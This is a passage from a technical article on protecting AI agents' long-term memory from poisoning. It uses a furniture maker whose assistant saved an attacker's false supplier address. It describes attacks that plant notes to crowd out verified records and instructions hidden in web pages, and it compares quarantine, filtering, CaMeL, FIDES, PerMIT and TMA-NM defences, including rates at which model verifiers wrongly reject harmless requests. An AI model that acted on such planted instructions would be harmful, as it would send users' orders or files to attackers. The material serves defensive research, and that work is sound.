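Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measured the costs for a related problem, in which staff roles determine who may read what. Separate indexes take extra space there because a record that two roles may read sits in both indexes. In a small example with three roles, this increased storage by half. Verified and quarantined items do not overlap, so a divided store avoids that cost. A shared index, on the other hand, makes each search examine more candidates. If $I$ is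 everything in the index and $V$ the part that the query may return, the number of candidates grows by the factor

$$\lambda=\left\lceil\frac{|I|}{|I\cap V|}\right\rceil$$

If one item in ten is verified, $\lambda$ is 10 and a search that would have kept 40 candidates must keep 400. Han and colleagues found a shared index more efficient when a query is allowed to read most of the collection. A query limited to verified items is unlikely to have that much access in an assistant with strict labels, because most of what the assistant saves comes from outside.

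For the furniture maker, two tables with separate permissions look like the best choice. A query that omits the filter condition exposes no quarantined content, and the database can still promote an entry in a single step that either succeeds or fails as a whole.

### Keeping the filter out of the model's reach

An agent usually searches its memory through a tool call, and the model writes the call's arguments. If one of those arguments sets the required level of trust, text in the context can lead the model to lower it, and the search will then return unverified items from quarantine. Ordinary code therefore has to set the trust level at a point the model cannot influence.

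Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, gives a concrete example. The project defines a common format for memory operations and supplies working software for five storage systems. When a write needs approval, the software stores the row with the value −1 in a column called `deleted_at`. Every recall query in the version built on the SQLite database then contains this condition:

`agent_id = ? AND deleted_at IS NULL`

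A pending row has a value in that column, so the query skips it as it would skip a deleted row. The caller can choose the search text, the number of results and a few other settings, but none of them changes the second half of the condition. When a reviewer approves the write, the software clears the value and the row becomes visible. The first half is weaker protection because the caller supplies the agent's identity, so it limits the model only if the surrounding code fills in that identity.

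The defaults in memorywire are less strict than its query. Approval is off unless the caller requests it, and a row without a mark counts as live. If a programmer forgets the flag, or runs an import script written before the flag existed, the new rows are immediately available for recall.

A divided store should fail closed, which means that any mistake or gap leads to less access instead of more. The query has to select only items labelled "verified". If it instead excludes items labelled "quarantined", an item with a misspelt label gets through, and in many search engines so does an item with no label. New rows should stay quarantined until code deliberately changes their label. If the verified set is unavailable, recall should return an error instead of searching the whole store.

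When a company adds this division to an existing store, none of the old items has a label, so they all go into quarantine on the first day. Until someone reviews the old notes, the assistant has roughly the empty memory that Sunil and colleagues got when their judge rejected every entry.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose an employee has typed in Norvale's real address from the signed contract, which puts it in the verified set. The attacker has published 20 web pages about ordering from Norvale, and the assistant has saved a quarantined note from each. In May the assistant needs five notes. The software fetches the 20 that best match the query, removes the quarantined ones and passes on the first five of whatever remains.

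All 20 planted notes outrank every verified one, so nothing remains once the planted notes are filtered out. They never reach the model, but neither does the company's own record of Norvale's address.

If the software removes the quarantined notes before ranking, the model gets the five best verified notes, the same five it would have received if the attacker had planted nothing.

If the software fetches the $n$ top-ranked items before filtering, and $t$ quarantined items outrank all the verified ones, at most $n-t$ verified items remain. With $n=20$, an attacker who plants 15 such notes achieves nothing, one who plants 18 leaves the model with two verified notes, and one who plants 20 leaves it with none. Fetching 100 items doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can plant 100 notes.

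Munirathinam ran into this problem with no attacker involved. While testing memorywire on two benchmarks of long-term memory, he kept the material for many questions in one database. The vector search picked its best matches first, and the filter on `agent_id` then removed rows belonging to other questions. When those rows dominated the matches, recall returned nothing. Giving each question its own database file raised the score from 0.286 to 0.417 on one benchmark and from 0.018 to 0.150 on the other, though each test used only 10 to 12 questions. He made this change in the test set-up, not in memorywire. The same filter removes pending rows, so a large number of pending writes could presumably still hide approved ones.

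Defences that inspect memories after retrieval have the same limitation. *MIND* (2026) trains a filter to remove poisoned records from the top results, but even a perfect filter cannot bring back genuine records that never reached the top. The loss may be considerable. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), an attacked, undefended memory lost 65% of its value, and only part of that loss came from the model adopting the false answer. Poisoned records crowding out genuine ones could account for some of the rest.

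### What real vector databases do

Large vector databases rarely compare a query with every stored vector. Many use HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours. A search starts at an entry point, moves repeatedly to neighbours closer to the query, and keeps a queue of the best candidates so far. This is fast but can miss some of the nearest vectors. Filtering by label is also harder, because the links are built without using labels.

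Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* describes three filtering modes. The first applies the filter while searching the graph and continues until it finds the requested number of matching items, if that many exist. The second searches and filters each part of a distributed index separately, which can miss matches. The third, still a preview feature, finds the top results across the whole index and then filters them, so an attacker who planted five items that outranked the verified ones could make a query for five items return nothing. Microsoft recommends the first mode and makes it the default, but indexes created before about October 2023 default to the second and must be rebuilt to change that default.

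According to OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results*, a filter placed inside the vector query applies during the search. The same filter placed outside the query applies afterwards and may leave far fewer results than requested. Neither placement returns quarantined items, so both would pass a test that checks only for leaked text.

pgvector filters after the index scan. Its manual calculates that if 10% of rows meet the condition and the search keeps the default 40 candidates, about four rows will survive on average. That average holds if verified items are spread evenly across subjects, whereas an attacker concentrates planted items around one query.

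Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, supply a measure for this. Let $\sigma_g$ be the share of the whole store that passes the filter and $\sigma_l$ the share of the query's nearest neighbours that passes it. Then

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_l/\sigma_g-1}{\sigma_l/\sigma_g+1}$$

is zero when the neighbourhood resembles the store as a whole, and −1 when nothing near the query passes. If the furniture maker has 10,000 notes and only the 20 planted ones are in quarantine, $\sigma_g$ is 99.8%. Among the 20 nearest neighbours of the Norvale query, $\sigma_l$ is zero, so $\rho$ is −1.

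Amanbayev and colleagues tested the databases on films and reviews, where the average value of $\rho$ was close to zero. They conclude that filtering after the search may be the best choice when most items pass, and Microsoft gives similar advice. This is sensible for film ratings, but in a store that attackers can write to, it would lead a designer with a 99.8% verified collection to filter after the search, which fails in that setting.

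Some databases keep searching until they have enough results. *Generalized Range Filtering Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes Milvus as doubling the number of items it fetches after each shortfall. With 20 planted notes, it would fetch 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items, finding its five verified notes on the fourth search. Amanbayev and colleagues found that a recent version of Milvus mainly filters first and switches to exact search when few items pass the filter. pgvector added an option to continue scanning, off by default, in version 0.8.0, which PostgreSQL announced as a remedy for "overfiltering". pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* gives its default limit as about 20,000 rows. Nobody is likely to plant that many notes about one hinge supplier, but a collection that copies pages from the open web could reach the limit.

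Even filtering during the search does not fully restore the results an unpoisoned store would give. The search still passes through quarantined items to reach verified ones, and Amanbayev and colleagues note that it can stop too early when few items match the filter. A cluster of planted items might therefore cause the search to miss a verified item even though the filter works correctly.

A separate index built only from verified items avoids this. So does an exact search, which applies the filter first and then compares the query with every remaining item. Elastic, the company behind another search engine, explains that filtering does not reduce the quality of an exact search, and *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (2026) recommends filtering first when very few items pass the filter. For 5,000 verified notes with vectors of 768 numbers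 each, the comparison takes fewer than four million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds.

Filtering slows searches more in large collections. On an index of one million vectors, Microsoft found that filtering during the search was about 30% slower than filtering afterwards when more than 30% of items passed the filter, and about seven times slower when fewer than 2% did. A separate index for verified items avoids most of this slowdown because it contains no quarantined items to search through.

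### Other routes to the same text

Vector search is only one of the ways in which stored text reaches the main model. The same limit has to apply to all of them:

- Keyword search. Microsoft's *Create a hybrid query in Azure AI Search* describes a search that runs a keyword query and a vector query in parallel and merges the results. In any system built this way, a filter on the vector half alone lets quarantined items in through the other.
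- Knowledge graphs. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, survey systems that link related memories and follow the links at recall. A search can start at a verified note about Norvale and arrive at a quarantined one, so the software has to check the label at every step. In memorywire, links can raise the score of items the search has already found but cannot add new ones.
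- Summaries and learned procedures. Some of the systems in that survey compress past episodes into general rules or workflows. The job that does this must either read only verified items or give its output the quarantined label, as the inheritance rule requires.
- Context compaction. A summary of the March session could carry the false address into the next one without any search of the store. Dash and colleagues recommend that compaction treat trusted and untrusted content differently.
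- Files that load at startup. No query fetches these, as the attack on Claude Code's memory files illustrated. The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) keeps untrusted candidate memories apart from the trusted memory that loads automatically. It allows only short structured entries into the trusted part, which makes that memory less expressive.
- Sub-agents. A helper agent with its own access to the store can read a quarantined note and repeat it in its reply to the main model. Either the helper works under the same limit or its reply counts as quarantined.
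- Exports and migrations. Labels can get lost when a company moves its memories to another product. Of the five storage systems that Munirathinam compared, two have a proper field for an item's source. The other three pack it into tags or other metadata, and two of those lose part of the metadata.

Amazon Web Services' guidance *Secure agent memory and state* lists a common mistake in which developers check what comes in through the public interface but let tool outputs, messages between agents and consolidated memories bypass the check.

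A database login that cannot read the quarantined set keeps that content out of every search of the store, including searches that programmers add later. Compaction and startup files need their own checks because they pass text to the model without a query. Quarantined items can also have some influence through caches and shared ranking statistics, even when none of their text reaches the model.

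### Partitioning by user or tenant

Many products already divide memory in another way, by owner. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends partitions by session, user, tenant (a customer organisation), agent or group. In Amazon's own memory service, a path such as `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences` gives each user a separate partition, and the software fills in the user's identity at call time. A separate access policy sets which paths the agent may use and blocks the request if the agent builds a wrong one.

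Partitioning the store confines poisoned content to the partition where it lands, but the content remains as readable there as everything else. With one partition per company, the Norvale note would have caused the same harm, since the employee in March and the colleague in May work for the same firm. One partition per employee would have protected the colleague, but it would have left the employee who did the research exposed and cut the colleague off from all the correct notes from March.

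Partitions stop an outsider from poisoning someone else's memory. AWS describes memory poisoning as "a lateral-movement problem", in which harm spreads from a compromised session to others. That description fits MINJA's attack on a shared memory but not the Norvale case, in which the victim's own assistant saved the poisoned content.

A system can combine the two divisions by recalling only items that have both the right owner and the verified label. The label matters most in shared partitions, because a single poisoned item there reaches every agent that reads the partition. AWS accepts shared partitions for things like common product knowledge, provided that somebody has deliberately authorised the sharing.

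### What restricted recall guarantees

Let $R(V,Q,x)$ be the list of items that recall hands to the main model for a request $x$, given a verified set $V$ and a quarantined set $Q$. A correct filter anywhere in the search guarantees

$$R(V,Q,x)\subseteq V$$

so the model reads no quarantined text through recall. Exact search over the verified items guarantees more. For any other quarantined set $Q'$,

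$$R(V,Q,x)=R(V,Q',x)$$

This is noninterference for the list of recalled items. Filtering after ranking satisfies the first condition but violates the second, as the case of the 20 planted notes shows.

Jiang and colleagues prove a similar property for the whole interface between the model and its memory. In their design, the memory can return only exact text from the readable store, fixed acknowledgements and error messages, decisions, and opaque handles, which are references the model can pass on but cannot read. They number endorsed and untrusted items separately, because in a shared sequence each planted item would shift the number of the next endorsed one. The part of their result about the model's reasoning assumes that the two runs have the same inputs, timing and random choices.

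Restricted recall alone does not cover text that the assistant reads directly, such as a web page it has just opened.

Limiting recall to the verified set hurts most when the needed fact is only in quarantine. Suppose Norvale's real address exists only as an unapproved note from the contract archive. In May, recall returns neither the correct address nor the false one. It may still return other items, because vector search returns the nearest matches, however distant, unless a programmer sets a minimum score. In Munirathinam's tests, all eight queries with no correct answer in the store still produced results.

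The model might therefore receive five verified notes about other suppliers and send the order to one of them. The recall software should at least set a minimum score and, if no note reaches it, report that it found no verified address, so that the assistant asks the colleague. If the assistant searches the web again instead, the attacker's page enters its context directly, and the company is again exposed to ordinary prompt injection.

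These drawbacks should be small for facts that employees type in anyway, such as delivery times and preferences. They are much larger for research, where almost everything comes from outside. An assistant that looks for new suppliers could recall hardly any of them.

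## Using quarantined content without letting the main model read it

An assistant that recalls only verified items has little information to use when the furniture maker wants new suppliers. But many tasks only require the assistant to move text from one place to another. To forward a supplier's price list to a colleague, the main model has to pick the right file and the right colleague, and it can do both without reading the prices.

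Software can give the main model an opaque handle in place of the quarantined text. A separate model, the quarantined reader, reads the text but has no tools and cannot pass free text to the main model. Four designs published between 2023 and 2026 build on this arrangement. They differ mostly in what happens when the hidden text determines something important, such as the address on an order.

### A reader without tools

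*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant made of two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software that carries text between them. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes that it may start following an attacker's instructions at any moment.

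Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model, which has seen the request and the variable names but not the email or the summary, then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

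Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it on.

This stops a planted command from reaching the model that has the tools, but it would not have protected the furniture maker's order. The privileged model would have told the reader to find Norvale's ordering address in the stored notes and the controller to send the order to whatever address the reader found. The plan would have been sensible, and the privileged model would never have seen the planted note, but the order would still have gone to the stranger because the attacker supplied the address.

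Willison had already called his own solution "pretty bad" in 2023 and listed other weaknesses. Users can be tricked into pasting untrusted text into their own requests, people who must approve every action soon click "OK" without looking, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the purpose of the design.

### Recording where each value came from

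The flaw with the address came to light through CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes that an attacker may have altered. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system deals with this. The main model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before anything untrusted has been read. For the Norvale order, the program might look like this:

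```
notes = search_quarantine("Norvale ordering address")
address = ask_reader("Find the ordering address", notes, type=Email)
send_email(to=address, body=order)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records what each value was derived from. Here `address` comes from `notes`, which came from a web page, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. Before each tool call, it checks a policy. The policy for `send_email` might require the user to approve any recipient that isn't a known address. The colleague would then be asked about the false address before the order went out.

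The main model sees only the user's request. Willison points out that this helps protect privacy. The reader has the easier job, so it can be a smaller model on the user's own computer, and the company that hosts the main model never receives the emails or notes.

CaMeL still requires its users to write policies, keep them up to date, and carefully answer the questions it presents. It also depends on a program that the main model writes in advance, without seeing the data.

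### Hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the main model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels all data the agent handles for integrity and confidentiality. The context also has a label, which becomes untrusted as soon as one untrusted item enters the context. To prevent this, FIDES puts a tool result into a variable only if the result would worsen the context's label. The main model can read everything else in full, including the trusted parts of a mixed result.

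Policies then apply to each argument of a tool call. For a messaging tool, a company could require that the choice of tool and the recipient come from trusted data but allow untrusted text in the message. Under that policy, FIDES would block the assistant from sending the order to an address from the quarantined note, but would let it send the note's text to a colleague, who might believe it.

For many tasks the main model can get by with variables alone. Costa and colleagues define these tasks precisely. Let $D$ be the possible states of the stored data, and $S(d)$ the set of sequences of tool calls and final replies that solve a task when the data are $d$. The task is data independent if

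$$\bigcap_{d\in D} S(d)\neq\varnothing$$

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent. So is the same task with a summary, if the reader writes the summary into a variable. "Do the tasks on my to-do list for today" is data dependent, since the right tool calls depend on the list.

For data-dependent tasks, FIDES gives the main model two ways to learn what a variable contains. It can open the variable, after which its context counts as untrusted and the policies may block later actions. Or it can ask the reader a question and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no, or one choice from a list. The software restricts the reader's output to that form. The answer's label records that it came from untrusted data and how much information it can carry. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer influence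 a consequential action.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, far too little to hold a planted command, and a choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. But one bit can be enough for an attacker. If the assistant asks whether Norvale is cheaper than the current supplier, an attacker can use false information on a page to get the answer "yes" and win Norvale the order. Repeated questions also let more information through, since ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 different outcomes.

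The formal guarantee of FIDES has a similar limit. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places an outsider can see, but an outsider who watches which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Ruling that out would require noninterference, which they consider too restrictive for an agent because it would forbid nearly every visible action after the agent read anything secret.

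When it enforced suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Without policy checks, attacks got through even though FIDES hid untrusted text in variables, which is consistent with the flaw in Willison's design. With enforcement on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, FIDES's added components reduced the share of completed tasks by 6.3%.

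### When the plan has to change

Most of AgentDojo's tasks can be planned in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to revise its plan along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. In one scenario, a large transfer prompts the bank to email a one-time code, which the agent has to find and enter. Many of the tasks also include third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

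CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the 12 models, even without an attack. Without a defence, the same models completed between 10% and 72%. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program, which cannot handle a step that becomes necessary only after the agent has read something. DRIFT, an earlier defence by Li and others, also makes a plan at the start but can amend it. With three commercial models, it completed 30% to 37% of the tasks, compared with 52% to 60% for the same models without a defence.

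CaMeL would probably do better in an office than the zero suggests. Because agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, Li and colleagues told them all to finish their tasks without asking the user. CaMeL relies on the user's approval when a value comes from an untrusted source, and an automated test has no user to give it. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran other defences on the same benchmark but left CaMeL out because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Jiang and colleagues accordingly cite the zero only for the CaMeL configurations in Li and colleagues' automated evaluation. Even so, an assistant that cannot react to a one-time code would be of little use for purchasing.

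### PerMIT's labels and operations

PerMIT, the memory design by Jiang and colleagues, leaves planning to the main model, which they call the protected model. This model can choose any next step and revise its plan after each reply. The software around it controls what it can read from memory and what it can pass to a tool, but does not inspect its reasoning.

Each stored item, or block, has one of five labels:

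- Typed: the user entered the text by hand.
- Confirmed: the user approved the exact text at a gate, the checkpoint where a person or a verifying model accepts or rejects it.
- Agent-composed: the protected model wrote the text as a note.
- Community-confirmed: enough other users approved the text, in a version of PerMIT with shared memory.
- Untrusted: everything else, including pasted text, all tool outputs and whatever the reader writes.

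The protected model can read every block except the untrusted ones, but being readable does not give a block authority. The model can use an agent-composed note as a reminder, for example, but the note alone cannot justify an email or a payment. PerMIT can let the agent read its own notes because the agent wrote them without having seen any unapproved text. The furniture maker's assistant, by contrast, had read the web page before it wrote its note in March. Under PerMIT, the quarantined reader would have written that note, so the note would have been untrusted.

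Blocks never change after the software writes them. When the user approves an untrusted text, the software makes a new confirmed copy and leaves the original in quarantine.

The protected model works with memory through seven operations:

| Operation | What it does | What the protected model receives |
|---|---|---|
| write | Stores a note that the protected model composed | An acknowledgement |
| recall | Looks up a particular block | The text if the block is readable, otherwise a handle |
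| fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle, even if the search found nothing |
| crystallize | Has the reader write a summary in a set format | A handle to a new untrusted block |
| display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| confirm | Asks for approval of the exact text for a stated use | The decision; after approval, the confirmed copy is readable |
| evict | Deletes one of the user's blocks | An acknowledgement |

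Only `confirm` can make untrusted text readable, and it does so for a stated use, which may be a particular tool or "reasoning". Approval for reasoning lets the protected model read the text but doesn't permit it to pass the text to a sensitive tool. PerMIT uses this approval to handle data-dependent tasks. For example, if a supplier emails instructions for opening an account, the user can approve the email for reasoning, and the protected model can then revise its plan. But any instructions planted in the email also enter the model's context.

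PerMIT also divides tools into sensitive tools, which have effects such as sending an email, and data tools, such as search. Passing a handle to either kind always requires the user's approval, even if the hidden text is identical to something the user has typed. When the protected model writes an argument for a sensitive tool itself, the user must approve it unless it exactly matches text that the user typed or already approved for that tool. An email that the protected model drafts from scratch therefore needs approval too. This is stricter than a FIDES policy that accepts untrusted text in a message to a trusted recipient, and it interrupts the user more often.

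### The dentist example

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the design with an attack that spans two sessions. It begins with an ordinary web search:

1. The user types the name and telephone number of a dentist, Dr. Lee. The protected model receives this text, and the software stores it as typed.
2. The protected model searches the web for the dentist. One result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's saved files to an attacker. The software stores the pages as untrusted, and the protected model receives only an acknowledgement.
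3. The protected model uses crystallize to get notes about the dentist. The reader's summary may include the planted instruction, so it stays untrusted. The protected model receives a handle.

In a later session, the user makes a request that could set off the attack:

4. The user asks the assistant to email Dr. Lee's number to the user's sister and types her address. The protected model receives the request.
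5. The protected model uses fill to look for the dentist's contact details. It receives a handle, the same one it would have received if the reader had found nothing.
6. The protected model calls the email tool with the sister's address as the recipient and the handle as the body. The address matches typed text and passes. The handle stops the call at the gate, and the protected model receives nothing yet. The gate lists the candidates that the reader found. For the selected one, it displays the exact text, the channel it came through, its label and the user's task.
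7. If the selected candidate is the planted instruction and the gate rejects it, the protected model receives a rejection and no email goes out. If the candidate is the telephone number and the user accepts it, the protected model receives the acceptance and an acknowledgement that the tool has run. The email contains exactly the text that the gate displayed.
8. When the user wants to email the number again, the protected model can recall the confirmed copy. It receives the text and needs no further approval for the email tool. Any other sensitive tool would require a new one.

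The protected model's plan in the later session comes entirely from the user's request, because the planted instruction has never been in the model's context. Passing the number through the gate is unnecessary in this example, since the user typed it in step 1 and the protected model could have read it there. It would be necessary if the number had come from the dentist's website.

If the user wrongly accepted the planted instruction in step 7, the sister would receive it as the text of an email, and the protected model could read the confirmed copy. To obey it, the model would have to pass the attacker's address to the email tool as the recipient. That address appears within the approved text but isn't identical to it, so the gate would stop the call and ask the user again. A user who had accepted the instruction might accept the address too.

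### Why the reader can be hostile

The quarantined reader processes the text that attackers write, so a designer should expect it to follow some of their instructions. PerMIT's proofs allow for any behavior by the reader. The reader can't act directly because it has no tools, and it can't persuade the protected model to act because all its output reaches that model as handles.

For the same reason, a summary of quarantined text stays quarantined. The reader may have copied a planted instruction into it or invented a fact at the attacker's request, and rewording text does not approve it. If it did, an attacker could get the false address treated as verified just by having the reader summarise it. Text that combines several approved items doesn't inherit their approval either, and Jiang and colleagues require a separate approval for it.

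In their implementation, the reader can search a store much larger than its context. The software loads the untrusted blocks into a programming environment, and the reader writes code to search them, calling additional models on long passages. Its instructions cover only accuracy, requiring it to copy values exactly, cite the block each one came from and report when it finds nothing. The software then checks that the answer has the required format and that each cited block exists. If either check fails, the result is an empty handle.

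The published procedure does not check that the value occurs in the cited block. A misled reader could therefore return the false Norvale address and cite the contract archive, or leave out the real address. PerMIT limits such a reader to supplying bad candidates, and the person at the gate has to notice the error. The gate helps somewhat by separating facts the software recorded, such as the channel, from unverified source information.

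### What Action Integrity guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem called Action Integrity: every argument that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved by the user, at its exact bytes, for that tool. Let $T$ be the set of values the user has typed and $A$ the set of pairs of a value and a tool that the user has approved. For every call of a sensitive tool $t$ with arguments $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the theorem guarantees

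$$a_i\in T\quad\text{or}\quad (a_i,t)\in A\qquad\text{for every } i$$

The approval may come at the time of the call or earlier. "Exact bytes" means that changing one character produces a different value, so approving Norvale's real address does not approve a lookalike.

The proof covers each kind of step the system can take. An empty store satisfies the condition. New untrusted blocks and the protected model's own notes add nothing to $T$ or $A$. An approval adds only the pair that the gate displayed. A sensitive call can use only typed values, previously approved values or values approved on the spot. The condition therefore still holds after any number of steps, whatever the attacker, the reader or the protected model does. A companion theorem, Reasoning Integrity, covers influence on the protected model's behaviour.

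Jiang and colleagues checked the core of the proof for a single user in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Some of the argument about processing many items in one batch has only a written proof that Lean has not checked. They acknowledge that Lean checks the mathematical model and cannot show that a company's software follows it.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The software labels each block according to its true source.
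- Stored blocks do not change.
- The gate displays exactly the text that will be used.
- Acceptance means that the user really intends that text for that tool.

Good engineering can satisfy the first three assumptions, although the marketing prompts that Microsoft found would be hard to label correctly. The assumption about acceptance is much harder to meet. A tired employee who clicks through ten approvals does not intend each one, and a language model making the decision may accept something the user would have refused. The theorem does not guarantee that either the employee or the model will decide accurately.

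### What an approval leaves open

An approval in PerMIT covers one value and one tool, but not the argument's position, the task, the purpose, the time or the call's other arguments. Each omission creates a gap.

In the Norvale case, it matters which field of an email the approval covers. Suppose the colleague asks the assistant to send an email containing the ordering address it has on file, so that someone can check it. The gate shows the false address, and the colleague approves it as the text of that email. But the approval covers every field of the email tool, so the assistant may now use the same address as a recipient. The colleague's attempt to have the address checked has made it possible for the order to go to the stranger.

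Separately approved values can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the colleague approves a new supplier's address for the email tool in May, then in June approves the company's customer list for the same tool so that the assistant can send it to the accountant. Each decision is reasonable, but together they allow the protected model to email the customer list to the supplier without asking anyone. It has no reason to do so if it plans well, but Action Integrity would not prevent it.

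Approvals don't expire either. If Norvale goes out of business and somebody else takes over its web domain, the old address stays approved until someone deletes the confirmed copy. Jiang and colleagues outline a way to let approvals lapse, but their proof doesn't cover it.

Text can also leak through data tools. Once the user has approved a text for any purpose, the protected model can read it and include it in a web search, because the basic design lets data tools accept whatever the protected model writes. The customer list could leave the company in a search query. A stricter setting requires approval for data tools as well.

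Jiang and colleagues say they chose to reuse approvals so that users don't have to answer the same question repeatedly. In Louck's TMA-NM, by contrast, each approval is valid only once and only for a particular action. Single-use approval seems better suited to orders and payments. A furniture maker that buys hinges four times a year, for example, could review each order's recipient and contents together, and would hardly notice the four extra questions.

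## Promoting items out of quarantine and withdrawing them again

The furniture maker's store now holds two quarantined ordering addresses for Norvale, the false one from the web page and the real one from the contract archive. A gate has to approve an address before the assistant can use it for an order. If the gate approves the false one, the order will go to the stranger even when the origin labels, the filter on recall and the opaque handles all work as designed.

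Jiang and colleagues built PerMIT so that every attack they consider comes down to this one decision, which the system logs together with the exact text. A company can then look up who approved what. It also means that the divided store is about as safe as its gate. Researchers have proposed four kinds:

| Gate | Who or what approves | How poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person whose task needs the item | The person accepts without checking |
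| Model | A language model that reads the item | The model finds the text convincing |
| Independent sources | Two or more trusted systems that hold the same value | The attacker controls enough of them, or one copied from another |
| Community | Many users or their agents, each approving for their own use | Enough reviewers make the same mistake |

### A person approving an exact value

PerMIT's gate doesn't show whether the address belongs to Norvale. To find out, the colleague has to open the signed contract or phone the supplier, which takes minutes, while accepting the item takes a second.

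Most approval requests are harmless, so people have little reason to read them carefully. If one request in a thousand is poisoned, someone who accepts everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and finishes sooner. The more requests people get, the less carefully they read them, a problem called approval fatigue. In a test on harmless tasks, Jiang and colleagues counted 98 to 125 calls to the gate for every 120 checks, or roughly one per check. Models made those decisions, so the test doesn't show how soon a person would stop reading.

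With PerMIT's reusable approvals, the user has to answer fewer of these questions, but only for texts they have already accepted. If a planted note keeps turning up in searches, the user can be asked about it repeatedly until somebody accepts it.

A company can ask fewer questions by asking only about actions where a mistake would be serious. It can also make the questions easier to answer. A colleague who reads "The company has never sent anything to this address, which comes from a web page" has a better reason to phone and check than one who sees only the address.

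### A model as verifier

Language models used as verifiers sometimes reject good content. Jiang and colleagues measured how often different verifiers rejected harmless requests, using seven models as the main agent. When the agent's own model did the verifying, it wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of requests. Two small Qwen models had wider ranges, 9% to 34% for the one with about 2 billion parameters and 5% to 32% for the one with about 4 billion.

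These rejections can make an assistant much less useful. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent and an ideal gate that was always right, PerMIT scored 89.7 out of 100 on a combined measure of seven abilities. With the same agent, it scored 50.3 when the larger Qwen model was the gate and 67.3 when the smaller one was, so a larger verifier is not always the better choice. Jiang and colleagues advise testing a small verifier with the agent it will serve.

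The verifiers let no attack through in these tests, though some attacks never exposed them to harmful text. A model that reads only the two Norvale addresses cannot tell which is real, for the same reason that the content filters failed. It is more likely to notice that a supposed telephone number is really an instruction to forward files. For payments and orders, a model is probably better used to flag suspicious requests for a person to examine, without the power to approve the rest. Given the rates of wrongful rejection, a person should also review its refusals.

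### Agreement between trusted sources

Louck's TMA-NM can approve a value without asking anybody if other trusted systems already hold it. Before a consequential action, the software takes the value that matters for security, such as the recipient of a payment, and applies these rules in order:

1. If no untrusted memory put forward the value, allow the action.
2. Otherwise, count the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, promote the memory and allow the action.
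3. Otherwise, look for an unused authorization from the user for this particular action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
4. Otherwise, refuse until the user confirms.

Trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same data. Louck's example is a company's internal supplier registry and a confirmation from a bank.

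The furniture maker might use its contract archive and its accounts system. If the bookkeeper copied Norvale's address from the contract into the accounts system, the two share a source and count as one. Software can compare recorded domains, but it can't detect this copying.

Louck used three models to test what happens when an attacker takes over trusted sources. No attack succeeded with one compromised source. With two independent compromised sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring three sources reduced this to zero. When the two compromised sources were in the same domain, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time if the software only counted sources, but none succeeded if it checked their domains. Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions, three or more for large payments and changes to access rights, and a fresh user authorization for the most dangerous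 actions. A higher threshold sends more requests to the user, which brings back the problem of fatigue.

The user's authorization covers one tool, one value and one amount, and it includes a time and a random number that the software accepts only once. If an attacker changes the address after the user approves the action but before it is sent, the software refuses the action because it no longer matches the authorization. PerMIT's reusable approvals, by contrast, leave permissions that someone may later have to find and cancel.

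Louck also tested TMA-NM on eight models with its mechanisms removed one at a time. Without promotion, the attack success rate stayed at zero, but the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 96% to 77%. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded 22% to 44% of the time, depending on how the attacker disguised them, which is as often as against an undefended agent. So the labels stop the attacks, and promotion lets the agent use legitimate outside information.

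The 19-point loss depends on how many test tasks needed outside information, and it would probably be larger for an assistant that looks for suppliers. The 96% also assumes that there are two trusted sources that agree, but a supplier new to the company is unlikely to be in two of its systems.

### Approval by a community

PerMIT can also pool the decisions of many users, so that each one doesn't have to check everything again. An item goes through these stages:

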